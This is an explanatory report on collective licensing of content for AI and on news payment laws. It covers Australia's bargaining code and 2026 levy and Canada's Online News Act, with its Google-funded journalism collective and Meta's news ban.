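| Copyright Licensing Agency, UK, business licence | Staff prompts, if the tool does not train on them | On sale since May 2025 |
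| Copyright Licensing Agency, UK, generative AI licence | Training, fine-tuning and retrieval | Publishers joining, no AI company named as a buyer |
| STIM, Sweden | Training on music | On sale since September 2025, first taken by a start-up |
| GEMA, Germany | AI music generators | On offer since 2024, with lawsuits against developers that did not buy |
| A pooled licence for publishers' content | Retrieval, checking of facts and display in answers | First buyer, Yahoo, in November 2026 |

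The licences sold to ordinary businesses do not cover the training of commercial models. Stephens, in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*, points out that the American and Australian licences are for use inside a licensed business. The UK business licence has the same limit, and according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*, neither prompts nor answers may be used for training. These products extend the old photocopying licence to AI tools. Their buyers are still many firms that each make many small uses, and pooling saves the most in such cases.

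Sources disagree on whether the UK's collective licence for AI training has launched. The Copyright Licensing Agency planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2025 with Publishers' Licensing Services and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society. The first stage came later and only invited publishers to opt in, according to Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme*. The licence and an online content store for AI companies were to follow. Gervais and Finlay describe the licence as recently launched, but *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), from October, lists it as still under development, and Publishers' Licensing Services was calling collective licensing "a possible route" that autumn. The same report puts known revenue from licensing data for AI at $3.2 billion since 2023 and gives no figure for collective licences.

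Publishers risk little by joining a collective licence. Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* reports that Publishers' Licensing Services charges a little over 5% of the money it handles and that members can still make their own deals. That freedom makes the licence less attractive to AI companies, because the largest publishers may sell their best material separately.

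The music societies have gone further. STIM's first AI licence went to Songfox, a Stockholm start-up, and requires software that traces generated music back to the works behind it. Under its licensing model, GEMA asks for 30% of an AI music generator's net income, plus a share when someone uses the generated music, for example in a shop. The 30% is about twice the American streaming rate for songwriters, although a streaming service also has to pay record companies.

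GEMA uses lawsuits to support the price of its licences. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for it against OpenAI over nine song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that on 31 July 2026 the same court found that the music generator Suno had infringed the rights in six compositions, in both its training copies and its outputs, and largely granted claims for an injunction, information and damages. An injunction makes going without a licence much worse for a developer. In the United States, where two judges have accepted training on books as fair use, a developer has less reason to buy one.

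The Yahoo licence does not address training. Deck (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that payments take account of how much content the product uses, how it uses it and whether it credits the publisher. An article used only to check a fact might earn less. A product that looks things up can log each article it opens, as a streaming service logs each song. Training leaves no comparable record of how much each work contributed, so a society that licenses training needs another rule for dividing the money.

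### Can a society license training data?

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, examined this question in a 2026 article in PNAS. According to *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the same issue, she concludes that large publishers may manage to negotiate licences, but that transaction costs for individual authors are so high that collective licensing is infeasible without some intervention.

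She set out the reasoning in a talk published in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026). She sees four routes to a collective licence in the United States, each with an obstacle. Voluntary licensing has the support of the Copyright Office and most rights holders' groups, but the country has few societies outside music to run it. Congress could impose a compulsory licence, but she thinks it is too dysfunctional to do so. A class action settlement would face the problems that defeated the Google Books agreement. A court could order a licence after a successful lawsuit, but only for the people who took part in the case.

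Her next objections concern the owners. Anyone who has ever posted text online may have a claim, and little of that text has a reliable record of ownership. With books, the right to license training may belong to the author or the publisher, depending on contracts that often predate the technology. A society would have to read those contracts or find another way to decide who holds the right. Societies also need authority from their own members, and Gervais and Finlay accept that many will need clearer mandates for AI. *Licensing works for AI* (2026) asks whether the Nordic societies' AI licences comply with the EU directive on collective management.

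Distributing payments also costs money. If a fund took in $1.5 billion, as much as the Anthropic settlement, and divided it among three billion works, each would earn 50 cents. A society that kept 5% would have 2.5 cents per work to find the owner, check the claim and send the money. Samuelson doubts that paying everyone even $50 would be cost-effective.

Some of her objections apply even if the owners are easy to find. She says AI companies think they need data, and an author who owns the rights to a book may not have a usable file of it. Reema Selhi, speaking for visual artists, made the same distinction between data and rights in evidence to the UK Parliament, saying that the agreements with image banks and publishers were content deals rather than copyright licences. Permission alone is worth less to a developer than permission with clean, well-organised files. The British plan for a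 content store appears to address this.

Samuelson also notes that American publishers and authors believe they need an exemption from antitrust law to set prices together. A licence requirement introduced now would burden newcomers, while companies that have already trained their models paid nothing.

Gervais and Finlay make the opposite case, though they do not answer her point by point. Their paper comes from the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. They argue that societies exist because transaction costs are high. A developer that wants millions of books could buy one blanket licence, which would be useful even where the law is unclear because it would replace the risk of conflicting rulings in different countries with a known price. In their account, large catalogues would still be licensed through direct deals,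 and the society would serve the owners whom no developer would approach individually.

Collective licensing works well for books, journals and music, where owners are mostly known and societies already pay them. It works much less well for the open web. The society has to find the owners instead of the developer, and the $424 million of unmatched royalties shows how hard that can be even for songs. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* objects that a voluntary licence covers only owners who know about it and choose to join, and that small creators often lack the time. A developer that has paid for the licence can still be sued by owners who have not joined.

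A collective licence's effect on competition depends on its terms. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) argues that private deals favour the few companies that can afford them, and that a collective or statutory licence with standard terms would help smaller developers. If the fee is a percentage of revenue, as GEMA proposes, a newcomer pays little until it has customers. A large upfront fee would have the effect Samuelson fears. With either fee, companies that copied works without paying keep that advantage unless the licence also charges for models already in use.

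An extended licence would fill the gap in coverage, but EU law makes it awkward for AI. Developers in the EU may already mine any work whose owner has not opted out, so they have no reason to buy a licence for those works. The second part of the Wolters Kluwer series explains that, unless the EU changes this rule, an extended licence could cover only works whose owners had already opted out, and those owners would have to opt out of the licence too. It adds that a licence for copying during training would not settle liability when a model reproduces a work it has memorised. According to Stephens, Spain proposed an extended licence for AI and pulled back after many rights holders objected.

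Societies also have little bargaining power against the largest AI companies. Wolters Kluwer observes that these companies can bypass the society and go directly to the big content suppliers. A radio station in the 1970s could hardly bypass ASCAP, because it needed nearly all the popular songs and had no defence if it played them without a licence.

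## Australia's news laws: compulsory bargaining, then a levy that deals can cancel

The largest technology companies can usually bypass a collecting society and choose which rights holders to pay. Australia has passed two laws to limit that freedom for news. Under the News Media Bargaining Code of 2021, digital platforms, chiefly Google and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), can be forced into arbitration if private negotiations with publishers fail. The News Bargaining Incentive of 2026 imposes a levy on platforms' advertising revenue, which they can cancel by signing deals with publishers.

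### The 2021 Code, step by step

A platform has no duties under the Code until a minister designates it. Under the Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Act* (2021), the minister must first consider whether the platform has much more bargaining power than Australian news businesses and whether it already contributes significantly to the news industry through agreements with publishers. The company then gets at least 30 days' notice.

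To register with the media regulator, ACMA, a publisher must have annual revenue above A$150,000, mainly produce news that matters to public debate, serve a mainly Australian audience and follow professional standards. A registered publisher can notify a designated platform that it wants to bargain over news on the platform's service. Bargaining can cover links and short extracts as well as whole articles, so a publisher can ask for payment even where it would have no copyright claim.

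Both sides must negotiate in good faith. If they have not agreed after three months, they go to mediation, which lasts two months, or four if both want more time. After that, only the publisher can send the question of payment to arbitration, which is decided by three arbitrators, or by one if both sides prefer.

The Code uses final-offer arbitration. Each side submits one figure, a lump sum for two years of the publisher's news on the service, and cannot change it. The panel must choose one of the two figures unless it thinks both would be highly likely to do serious harm to news coverage or to consumers, in which case it may adjust the more reasonable one. The panel weighs what the news is worth to the platform, what the publisher gains from appearing there, both sides' costs, the burden on the platform and the imbalance in bargaining power.

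Suppose the panel thinks the news is worth A$10 million and picks whichever side's figure is closer. If the publisher asks for A$18 million and the platform offers A$4 million, the platform wins, because its figure is A$6 million away and the publisher's is A$8 million away. The publisher would have won by asking for A$15 million. If the panel split the difference instead, a publisher could raise its award by asking for more. Because neither side knows the panel's valuation, an extreme figure is risky and an early settlement is attractive.

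### Deals without designation

No minister has designated a platform, and no panel has chosen between two offers. The threat of designation was enough to get platforms to sign agreements with publishers. A designated platform could have faced arbitration with every registered publisher, and each publisher could have sought it again after two years. The platform would also have had other duties, such as giving 14 days' notice of algorithm changes likely to have a significant effect on traffic to news. The minister had to consider a platform's existing agreements before designating it, so signing agreements was the obvious way to avoid designation.

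Google and Meta made more than 30 deals (13 of them Meta's) in the Code's first year, according to the Australian Treasury's consultation paper *News Bargaining Incentive* (2025). The government's 2022 review concluded that the companies would almost certainly not have made these deals without the Code. Widely reported estimates put the deals' value at A$200 million to A$250 million a year, of which Meta paid about A$70 million. Confidentiality clauses prevent anyone from checking these figures, though the Treasury had received nothing that contradicted them.

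The deals went to a cross-section of news businesses, according to the Australian Treasury. Publishers without a deal could not force one, because only designated platforms have to bargain. The platforms chose which publishers to pay and had to convince only the minister that they had paid enough.

### Leaving by dropping the news

The Code makes a platform pay only for news that it carries. If a platform removes all news from its service, it has nothing to bargain over, so designation has no effect. Meta had already blocked news in Canada in response to a similar law. In 2024 it declined to renew its Australian deals, which had provided about a third of the money.

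In *News Media Bargaining (Administration) Bill 2026, second reading debate* (Henderson, 2026), opposition senator Sarah Henderson accused Meta of breaking the law. The accusation seems wrong, because the Code's duties apply only to designated platforms and Meta's contracts had expired.

The government could still have designated Meta, but Meta might have responded by removing news. The Treasury warned that a withdrawal would hurt every publisher, including the many small ones that rely on platforms to reach readers and had never had a deal. Henderson says that Rod Sims, a former head of the competition regulator, favoured a simple change to the law that would treat a platform as carrying news whether it did or not. The government instead designed a charge that a platform owes even if it carries no news.

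### Who owes the new charge, and how much

Parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive on 20 August 2026. KPMG's *Australia* (2026) describes two tests for whether a corporate group owes the charge. The group must run a social media service with more than 5 million average monthly users in Australia, or a search service with more than 10 million. It must also earn more than A$250 million a year from Australian digital advertising on those services. The government expects Google, Meta and TikTok to qualify. It also removed an exemption for professional networks to include Microsoft's LinkedIn, though in early August it did not know whether LinkedIn's advertising revenue was large enough.

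The enacted rate is 2.75%, but press reports differ because the government changed it just before the final vote. CCIA's *Australia’s Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), a paper by an American technology lobby, traces the rate from the original plan of 2.25% of all Australian revenue. The bill introduced on 13 August set it at 2.5% of digital advertising revenue alone, and a government amendment then raised it to 2.75%. Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, and Gray (2026), in *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament*, both reported 2.5%.

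The law came into force on 27 August 2026, but the tax office (ATO) says it applies from the 2025–26 financial year. A company whose accounts follow the calendar year counts 2025 as its first year, so some descriptions date the charge from 1 January 2025.

Each year's charge is based on revenue from two years earlier, so the charge for 2026–27 depends on revenue in 2024–25. This lets a platform know its bill before it negotiates. The government had planned a three-year gap but shortened it after publishers complained (Gosby, 2026, *Labor shifts News Bargaining Initiative after media backlash*). When advertising revenue is growing, a shorter gap means a larger charge.

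The Treasury set the original rate by working backwards from the old deals, which it estimated had cost the platforms about 1.5% of their Australian revenue. It wanted each A$1 spent on a deal to cancel A$1.50 of the charge. At a rate of 2.25%, a platform could cancel the whole charge by spending 1.5% of its Australian revenue on deals. The rate was therefore meant to reproduce what the 2021 threat had achieved, and was not based on a new estimate of what news is worth to a platform.

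### Cancelling the charge

Each A$1 a platform pays to a large news group cancels A$1.50 of the charge, and each A$1 paid to a small or medium one, broadly a business with turnover below A$50 million, cancels A$2. A platform gets no reduction unless it has made new payments to at least eight news groups in the year, and payments to any one group can cancel at most a quarter of the charge. If a platform meets the eight-group rule and pays more than is needed to cancel the charge, it can carry the excess forward to later years, but it never gets a refund.

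Take a platform with A$4 billion of Australian digital advertising revenue. At the 2.5% in the press reports, its charge would be A$100 million. It could cancel that with A$66.7 million of deals with large publishers or A$50 million with small ones. The enacted rate raises all three figures by a tenth:

| | At 2.5% | At 2.75%, as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charge if the platform makes no deals | A$100 million | A$110 million |
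| Deals with large publishers that cancel it | A$66.7 million | A$73.3 million |
| Deals with small publishers that cancel it | A$50 million | A$55 million |
| Cost of the large-publisher deals after company tax | A$46.7 million | A$51.3 million |
| Cost of the small-publisher deals after company tax | A$35 million | A$38.5 million |

The last two rows reflect a second advantage of deals. A platform can generally deduct payments to publishers from its taxable profit, but it cannot deduct the charge. At Australia's company tax rate of 30%, A$73.3 million of deals costs the platform A$51.3 million after tax, while the charge costs A$110 million. This assumes the group has enough taxable profit in Australia to use the deduction. A platform that books most of its profit elsewhere gains less.

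The cap and the minimum number of groups affect the mix of deals. The cap is a quarter of the A$110 million charge, or A$27.5 million. A large publisher's deal reaches it at A$18.3 million and a small publisher's at A$13.75 million. If the platform signs three large publishers at that limit and five small ones at A$2.75 million each, it spends A$68.75 million in total and owes none of the charge.

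The eight-group rule may help small publishers less than it appears to. KPMG's account mentions no minimum size for a deal, so a platform might cancel the charge with four large deals at the limit and token payments to four other groups. The law has anti-avoidance rules, which, according to JWS's *Changes to Australia’s news media bargaining laws* (2026), apply to schemes whose main purpose or effect is to reduce the charge. But every deal reduces the charge, as Parliament intended, so it is hard to predict which deals the tax office would treat as avoidance.

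### What the charge does to bargaining

Under the Code, a platform that didn't want to make deals could drop news and pay nothing. Now the platform in the example faces a charge of A$110 million if it makes no deals. Each dollar it pays a large publisher cuts that charge by A$1.50, so a deal can save it money even if the news is worth nothing to it.

That stops once the charge reaches zero, because further deals bring only credits for later years. The A$73.3 million is therefore close to the most the platform will spend on large publishers, who compete for shares of it. A publisher that asks for too much can lose its place to another, as long as the platform still has deals with eight groups.

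A publisher without a deal gets only a share of whatever charge the platforms pay. If every platform cancels its charge through deals with other publishers, it gets nothing. The Code remains in force, so the publisher can still hope that the government will designate a platform and that arbitration will follow, but the government now has less reason to designate one.

Total payments should be larger than before if the government's estimates are right. Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, said on 3 August 2026 that at a 2.5% rate, deals would bring publishers A$200 million to A$250 million a year, compared with A$350 million to A$400 million if the platforms paid the charge instead, according to an Australian Government transcript. At 2.75%, the charge would be A$385 million to A$440 million on the same revenue, though Maguire (2026) reports a more cautious figure of more than A$300 million.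 Publishers had doubted the official estimates from the start. Henderson also pointed out that deals in 2021 were already worth A$250 million, the top of Mulino's range, which is why the opposition pressed for the higher rate.

### Dividing the money that deals do not cancel

The government keeps none of the charge. A separate law, the News Journalism Payments Act, distributes it to publishers by a formula. According to an analysis by Julie Eisenberg of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), ten per cent is set aside first. This is split equally between Australian Associated Press, the national newswire, and grants for news organisations with revenue under A$150,000, which are too small to register under the Code.

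The other 90% goes to registered publishers that apply, in proportion to the number of full-time editorial staff they employ. The count includes staff who find, check, report or edit core news and can include freelancers, but it excludes presenters and opinion writers. Each worker counts as 1.2 workers if the publisher is small or medium, is regional, or serves diverse communities.

Suppose the platform in the example makes no deals and pays its A$110 million. The newswire and the small grants get A$5.5 million each, which leaves A$99 million. If the applicants have 5,000 weighted workers in total, the payment is A$19,800 per weighted worker. A national group with 1,000 editorial staff receives A$19.8 million. A regional paper with 20 staff counts as having 24 and receives A$475,200, or A$23,760 for each actual worker.

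Publishers must say that they plan to keep their editorial staff and maintain staff numbers during the following year, with some allowance for vacancies they cannot control. Anika Wells, the communications minister, said she chose staff numbers as the measure because every news executive she met wanted to avoid sacking journalists. Henderson would also have counted commentators, since newspapers often move senior reporters into opinion writing.

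Publishers face no such condition on money from a deal. The Treasury had proposed letting them spend it as they liked because these were commercial contracts. The fund is therefore a more reliable way to pay for journalism, although the law gives platforms a strong incentive to keep it empty. Publishers that already have deals can also draw on the fund. Several submissions to the government called this double-dipping, but the Act does not prevent it.

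### Who picks the winners

Eisenberg's main criticism is that "the power hasn't really shifted". Platforms chose which publishers to pay under the Code and still can, with the added option of paying into the fund. Her colleagues had argued from the outset for a simpler tax on platforms, with the money divided fairly and no deals.

The Treasury left the choice of publishers to the platforms because a publisher guaranteed a deal by law could hold out for any price. The government preferred to limit the concentration of deals and raise the reward for small ones. Under pressure, it then raised the minimum number of groups from four to six to eight. In early August it also cut the maximum share of the charge that deals with one publisher could offset, from 25% to about 17%. Nine and News Corp objected that this undervalued the companies that employ the most journalists, and the government restored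 the 25% limit, according to AdNews' *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'* (2026).

Some publishers doubted that the discounts would persuade platforms to sign deals. PIJI reports that Scott Purcell, co-founder of the online magazine Man of Many, said no technology company would trade "a global precedent for a discount here, at any offset rate". Signing deals in Australia makes it easier for other governments to ask for the same, whereas a platform that pays the charge can describe it as a tax it never agreed to. On the figures above, paying the charge to avoid that precedent costs the example platform about A$59 million a year after tax, a small sum for a company that earns hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. The charge therefore gives the Australian branch a much stronger incentive than it gives the head office, and nobody yet knows which of them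 will decide.

### What the payment is for

Meta objects that the charge has no credible connection to news. It argues that publishers post their stories on its services voluntarily and for free, and keep the advertising revenue from the extra readers (AdNews, *Meta argues the NBI will leave Australian journalism dependent on its revenue*, 2026). This objection was partly to the draft's wider revenue base, which the government later narrowed.

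Ministers have mostly defended the levy as payment for an input. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that nobody should profit from a journalist's work without paying for it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australia’s Albanese Stands Firm on News Tax for Tech Companies* (2026). This fits the Code, under which platforms paid for the news they carried, but it does not explain why a platform that carries no news owes the same 2.75%.

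The Treasury's argument fits the new law better. It holds that the market produces too little journalism because reporting holds governments to account, which benefits even people who never read it. It adds that advertising used to pay for journalism, and that the companies that gained most from advertising's move online should now contribute. Meta is right that the charge is not a price for using news, but a charge meant to share that gain and fund a public good does not need to be one.

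### AI services stay outside

Google complained that the April draft left out Microsoft, Snapchat and OpenAI despite what it called a "major shift in how people consume news", in a statement carried by Michigan Public (2026). The final law brought in LinkedIn but not OpenAI. According to JWS, a service that works solely or primarily through large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, does not count as a search service, but a search engine that uses such a model to summarise its results does. KPMG describes the exclusion more narrowly, as covering AI services that answer without searching the internet. The two descriptions could therefore lead to different conclusions about chatbots that look up news before they reply.

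Mulino said the government had deliberately kept AI separate. The Attorney-General is leading a review of copyright and AI, which Mulino expects to produce fair payment for all kinds of creators. For now, AI companies pay only the publishers they choose to sign contracts with.

The separation is defensible in principle, since using an article to write an answer is different from linking to it. But it leaves the charge open to the problem that reduced the American and Canadian levies on copying. If Australians move from search engines to chatbots, the advertising revenue on which the charge depends could shrink while the use of journalism grows. A charge on advertising would also miss chatbots funded by subscriptions, unless Parliament changed both the list of services covered and the kind of revenue charged.

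### Pressure from the United States

Most of the companies that the law targets are American, and both the companies and the US government have objected to it. Australian media reported in April that the Trump administration had likened the plan to "foreign extortion", according to Bloomberg Law. In June Meta claimed that the charge would breach Australia's free trade agreement with the United States and could prompt an American response (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*). After the law passed, some Republicans called for retaliation against a "loser country" (Gao, 2026, *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges*).

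CCIA makes the most detailed legal case. The trade agreement bars governments from making an advantage conditional on buying domestic content. CCIA argues that relief from the charge is such an advantage, and that a platform gets it only by paying for Australian news. It adds that in practice the thresholds cover foreign companies but not their Australian competitors.

Albanese replied that Australia is a sovereign nation and will decide in its own interest. Mulino said he was confident that the law complies with the agreement, but did not give the legal reasoning. The Treasury's consultation paper contains a partial answer, because a publisher need not be Australian-owned to qualify for a deal. News Corp, likely to be one of the main recipients, has its headquarters in New York. But a qualifying publisher must operate mainly in Australia for Australian readers, so the argument about domestic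 content still applies.

American pressure may have made the scheme more complicated. Eisenberg suspects the government kept the link to private deals, instead of choosing a plain tax, at least partly for trade reasons. This did not satisfy CCIA, which wants Australia to repeal the law and the United States to prepare trade measures.

### The first payments

When a reporter asked on 3 August whether any platform had signed new deals in response to the plan, Mulino named none. He said several companies were waiting for the final text and he expected talks to follow. A platform must file its first return within six months of the end of the financial year, by 31 December 2026, and pay within 21 days of its assessment, so the first money may not reach the fund until January 2027.

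That first payment could be large. Deals count only if the platform completes them before its accounting year ends, and for companies that report by calendar year, the first year ended eight months before Parliament voted. A platform that had let its deals lapse, as Meta had, could no longer sign new ones for that year. Transitional rules soften this by accepting a wider range of existing contracts, including some with unregistered publishers and some that are partly for advertising. Companies that report by calendar year have until 31 December 2026 to complete deals that count for the second year.

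## Canada's Online News Act: a bargaining law that became one fund

Canada modelled its Online News Act of June 2023 on Australia's original bargaining code. Parliament expected the big platforms to make many separate deals with publishers, with arbitration wherever talks failed. The Act has produced one deal, under which Google pays C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, into a fund that more than 400 news organisations share. Meta pays nothing, because it removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

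### Why the bargaining never started

The government had considered a fund from the beginning. In 2021 it consulted on two designs, (1) a bargaining code with arbitration and (2) compulsory contributions to an independent fund, and chose the code. *Regulations Respecting the Application of the Online News Act* (Canada Gazette, 2023) gives this history and the first draft of the detailed rules.

The Australian code applies only to companies that a minister designates, whereas Canada's Act covers any search engine or social network with at least 20 million monthly users in Canada whose owner earns more than C$1 billion a year worldwide. A company that meets this test must report itself to the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC). Publishers can then make it bargain for 90 days and go through mediation for another 120. If that fails, arbitrators have 45 days to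 choose one side's final offer (Avarello 2025, *Status Report on the Implementation of the Online News Act 2024-2025*).

A platform can apply for an exemption from all of this by showing the CRTC that it already has agreements that pay publishers fairly, support local news and reach a wide range of outlets, including Indigenous ones.

A platform can also avoid the Act by dropping news, since the Act applies only to platforms that make news available in Canada. On 29 June 2023, a week after the law passed, Google announced that it would remove links to Canadian news from its search engine once the law took effect. Meta made a similar announcement in July and began blocking news in August. The government therefore wrote the detailed rules when Meta had already blocked news and Google was threatening to remove it.

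### How C$100 million replaced a formula

The September 2023 draft said how much a platform's deals had to be worth in total to earn an exemption:

platform's worldwide revenue × Canada's share of world GDP (about 2%) × 4%

The first two terms together approximate the platform's Canadian revenue, which companies do not necessarily publish. The whole formula comes to 0.08% of worldwide revenue. Google's search advertising earned about US$162 billion in 2022, or roughly C$211 billion, so its deals would have needed to total about C$169 million a year. OBJ, an Ottawa business publication, put the combined total for Google and Meta at C$230 million, which leaves about C$60 million for Meta.

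Google objected that the formula set a minimum but no maximum, so arbitration or further claims could keep raising its costs. Several publishers shared the concern because they feared Google's departure would hurt their own businesses. The final rules, published with the government's reasons in Canada Gazette's *Online News Act Application and Exemption Regulations* (2024), drop the formula. Other platforms face a looser test, in which the CRTC considers their share of Canadian online advertising. Google, as the largest search engine, meets the test by paying C$100 million a year.

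The final sum is about 60% of what the formula would have required from Google, and 43% of what it would have raised from Google and Meta together. The two companies took C$9.7 billion in 2021, or 79% of Canada's C$12.3 billion online advertising market. The formula would have required about 2.4% of that revenue, and the final sum is about 1%. The deals under Australia's code came to roughly 1.5% of Australian revenue.

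The gap is likely to widen, because the final sum rises only with consumer prices. If Google's search revenue grew by 10% a year and prices by 2.5%, the formula would require about C$272 million when the exemption came up for renewal after five years, while the indexed payment would be about C$113 million.

The government said that it wanted to keep Google in the Canadian news market, and that the sum was in line with what Google paid in other countries. The amount therefore reflects what Google would accept more than any estimate of what news is worth to a search engine. The deal was still reasonable for publishers if the alternative was no money and no Canadian news on Google.

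The final rules allowed a single agreement as well as a fixed price. Google could sign with one group of publishers, as long as the group stayed open to every publisher that had answered a public call and the group divided the money equitably. The CRTC then had to treat most of the remaining conditions as met. The rules also specify that an agreement need not include payment for merely linking to news. Google had asked for this because it did not want the payment to count as a "link tax".

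More than 600 news businesses, with 1,435 outlets, responded to Google's call in early 2024. Google also invited organisations to apply to run the fund, and chose the Canadian Journalism Collective, a non-profit company that a group of publishers and broadcasters founded in May 2024. The CRTC granted Google a five-year exemption in October 2024 (CRTC, 2024), and Google made its first payment in December. Google also covers the regulator's costs under the Act, about C$2.7 million in 2025–26 according to The Wire Report's *CRTC charging Google $2.71M to cover Online News Act costs* (2025).

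### Who gets a share

A news business qualifies if it holds a federal tax designation as a journalism organisation, runs a licensed community or campus station, or is an Indigenous news outlet. Otherwise it must cover general news, employ at least two journalists in Canada and follow a code of ethics. The collective accepts new applicants every year, because the CRTC made this a condition of the exemption.

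The collective divides the money among news businesses according to the hours their employees spent producing original online news in the previous calendar year. It converts these hours into full-time jobs, so two half-time reporters count as one full-time reporter. The number of people who find a business's articles through Google does not affect its share.

The hardest question was whether freelancers should count. Small publishers, which rely on freelancers, wanted them included, while a group of large companies, among them Bell Media, Corus and the public broadcaster CBC, wanted them left out. As a compromise, the collective proposed giving freelancers a lower weight, but it did so only in its final reply, when no one else could comment. The CRTC decided to count only employees, because the regulations mention employees and not freelancers, and because employment records are easier to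 check. As a result, a small outlet that pays freelancers for half of its reporting receives nothing for that half.

The regulations also cap what broadcasters can receive. The government's reason was that newspapers depend more on platforms to reach readers, and that CBC already receives public money. The figures for the first year come from Quintet (2026), in *Audit Reveals $60M in Google News Funds Paid Before Checks Were Done*:

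| Recipients | Cap | Received for the first year | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspapers and other publishers | none | C$60.7 million | 63% |
| Private and community broadcasters | 30% | C$29.2 million | 30% |
| CBC/Radio-Canada | 7% | C$6.86 million | 7% |

Each group of broadcasters received about as much as its cap allowed, so both caps had an effect. Suppose, for example, that publishers, private broadcasters and CBC each employed 2,000 journalists and shared C$100 million. Without caps, each journalist would bring in about C$16,700. With them, each would bring in C$31,500 for publishers, C$15,000 for private broadcasters and C$3,500 for CBC.

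For the first year, 445 businesses received a total of C$96.7 million. In the first instalment, Bell Media received C$5.3 million and Voice of the Shuswap, a community radio station in British Columbia, received C$153.92. In 2026 the number of recipients fell to 425, while inflation raised the total to C$102.5 million. *News outlets received $60M under Online News Act* (Legree, 2026) lists that year's largest payments, which included C$10.3 million to the newspaper group Postmedia, C$8.6 million to Bell Media, C$7 million to Corus and C$4.1 million to *The Globe and Mail*. These four received about 29% of the money because payments are based on staff numbers and companies with large newsrooms employ most of the journalists.

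The collective may keep at most 2% for its running costs, less than half of what the British publishers' society charges for collective licences. Its costs can be this low partly because it collects from a single payer and does not have to measure how anyone uses an article.

### Paying before checking

A cheap and quick system has to rely on self-reported information from applicants. Publishers wanted their money soon, so in March 2025 the collective began paying out about C$60 million, or 60% of the expected total, based on hours it had not yet audited. It then hired an accounting firm to check the claims before paying the rest.

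In October 2026, the CRTC published an independent auditor's report on the first year. Some businesses had counted freelancers as employees. Others had overstated their staff or could not document their claims, and some had too few staff to qualify. The collective has recovered part of the money and is writing off what it cannot get back. The report omits the amounts to protect the businesses' confidential information.

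Gabriel van Loon, a member of the collective's board, told Legree that the collective had checked every applicant's basic eligibility before the first payment and had deliberately left the detailed check of hours until later. The remaining 40% served as a buffer, and the collective deducted overpayments from later funding or recovered them directly. Van Loon said less than 0.1% of the first year's payments, or under C$100,000, could not be recovered.

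That figure addresses the complaint that the money was lost, but it doesn't show how much the collective overpaid. If 10% of claims were inflated and the collective recovered nearly all the excess, the unrecoverable share would still be tiny. Only the total of overpayments, which is secret, would show how far the fund can trust its applicants. Errors also matter more in a fixed fund than under separate contracts, because every dollar one newsroom wrongly claims reduces the others' shares. The collective checked all claims before paying in 2026, and van Loon said it will keep doing so.

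Legree's employer has a stake in the fund. Its parent company, Hill Times Publishing, received C$333,805 in 2025 and C$409,474 in 2026.

### What Meta's departure cost

Meta's ban has now lasted more than three years. *Old News, New Reality* (2024), a report by the Media Ecosystem Observatory at McGill University and the University of Toronto, compared Canadian news outlets' social media activity before and after the ban and surveyed Canadians about where they got their news. Outlets lost about 85% of their likes, comments and shares on Facebook and Instagram and did not make up the loss on other platforms. About 30% of local outlets had stopped posting on social media altogether.

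A comparison over time cannot separate the effect of the ban from other changes in those months, but such a large, sudden fall is hard to explain otherwise. The financial loss to publishers is much less clear, because a "like" earns a publisher nothing by itself, while visits to its website can bring in advertising revenue and subscribers. Local outlets without a well-known website probably depended on Facebook most.

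Some recipients of Google's money said in the auditor's report that they "made more money before the removal of news", as Geist (2026) notes in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*. These are recollections rather than audited accounts, but they show that the C$100 million overstates what the Act added. Before the Act, Meta also paid some Canadian publishers for news, so the industry lost both that income and the traffic from Meta.

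Whether Meta has removed all news is disputed. MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), a post on a blog that supports the Act, says that Meta blocks established news organisations but lets peripheral outlets post stories from the Canadian Press, the national news agency, every day. A legal challenge over this had been before the CRTC for 290 days by 21 November 2026. The Act covers platforms that make news available, so if the CRTC finds that Meta still does, Meta could face the same duty to bargain that Google paid to be exempted from.

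### Talks on Meta's return

Meta now hopes to bring news back to its platforms in Canada without paying for it. Rachel Curran, its head of public policy in Canada, told Politico in early November that news would "very likely" return as part of trade talks between Canada and the US, and that Meta hoped for this by the end of the year (Heer, 2026, *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*). Heer read the statement as a pressure tactic and pointed out that Canada had already withdrawn its digital services tax in 2025, another charge that fell largely on American technology companies.

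Global News' *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says* (2026) reports that the culture minister, Marc Miller, declined on 18 November to discuss any talks with Meta. The reported terms come from an anonymous official. As MediaPolicy.ca describes them, Meta would restore news and receive an exemption without paying publishers for it. It would then seek licences from publishers it chose, to use their news in its AI products, as it already does with Reuters and News Corp. A minor item in the proposal would have Meta pay the salaries of two administrators at the collective.

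The present rules do not appear to allow this. The CRTC must consider whether a platform's agreements pay publishers fairly and provide enough money, in total, to help sustain Canadian news. Exempting a platform that pays nothing would probably require new regulations or a change to the Act. AI licences might count towards the total, but the money would go only to publishers that Meta wanted to sign.

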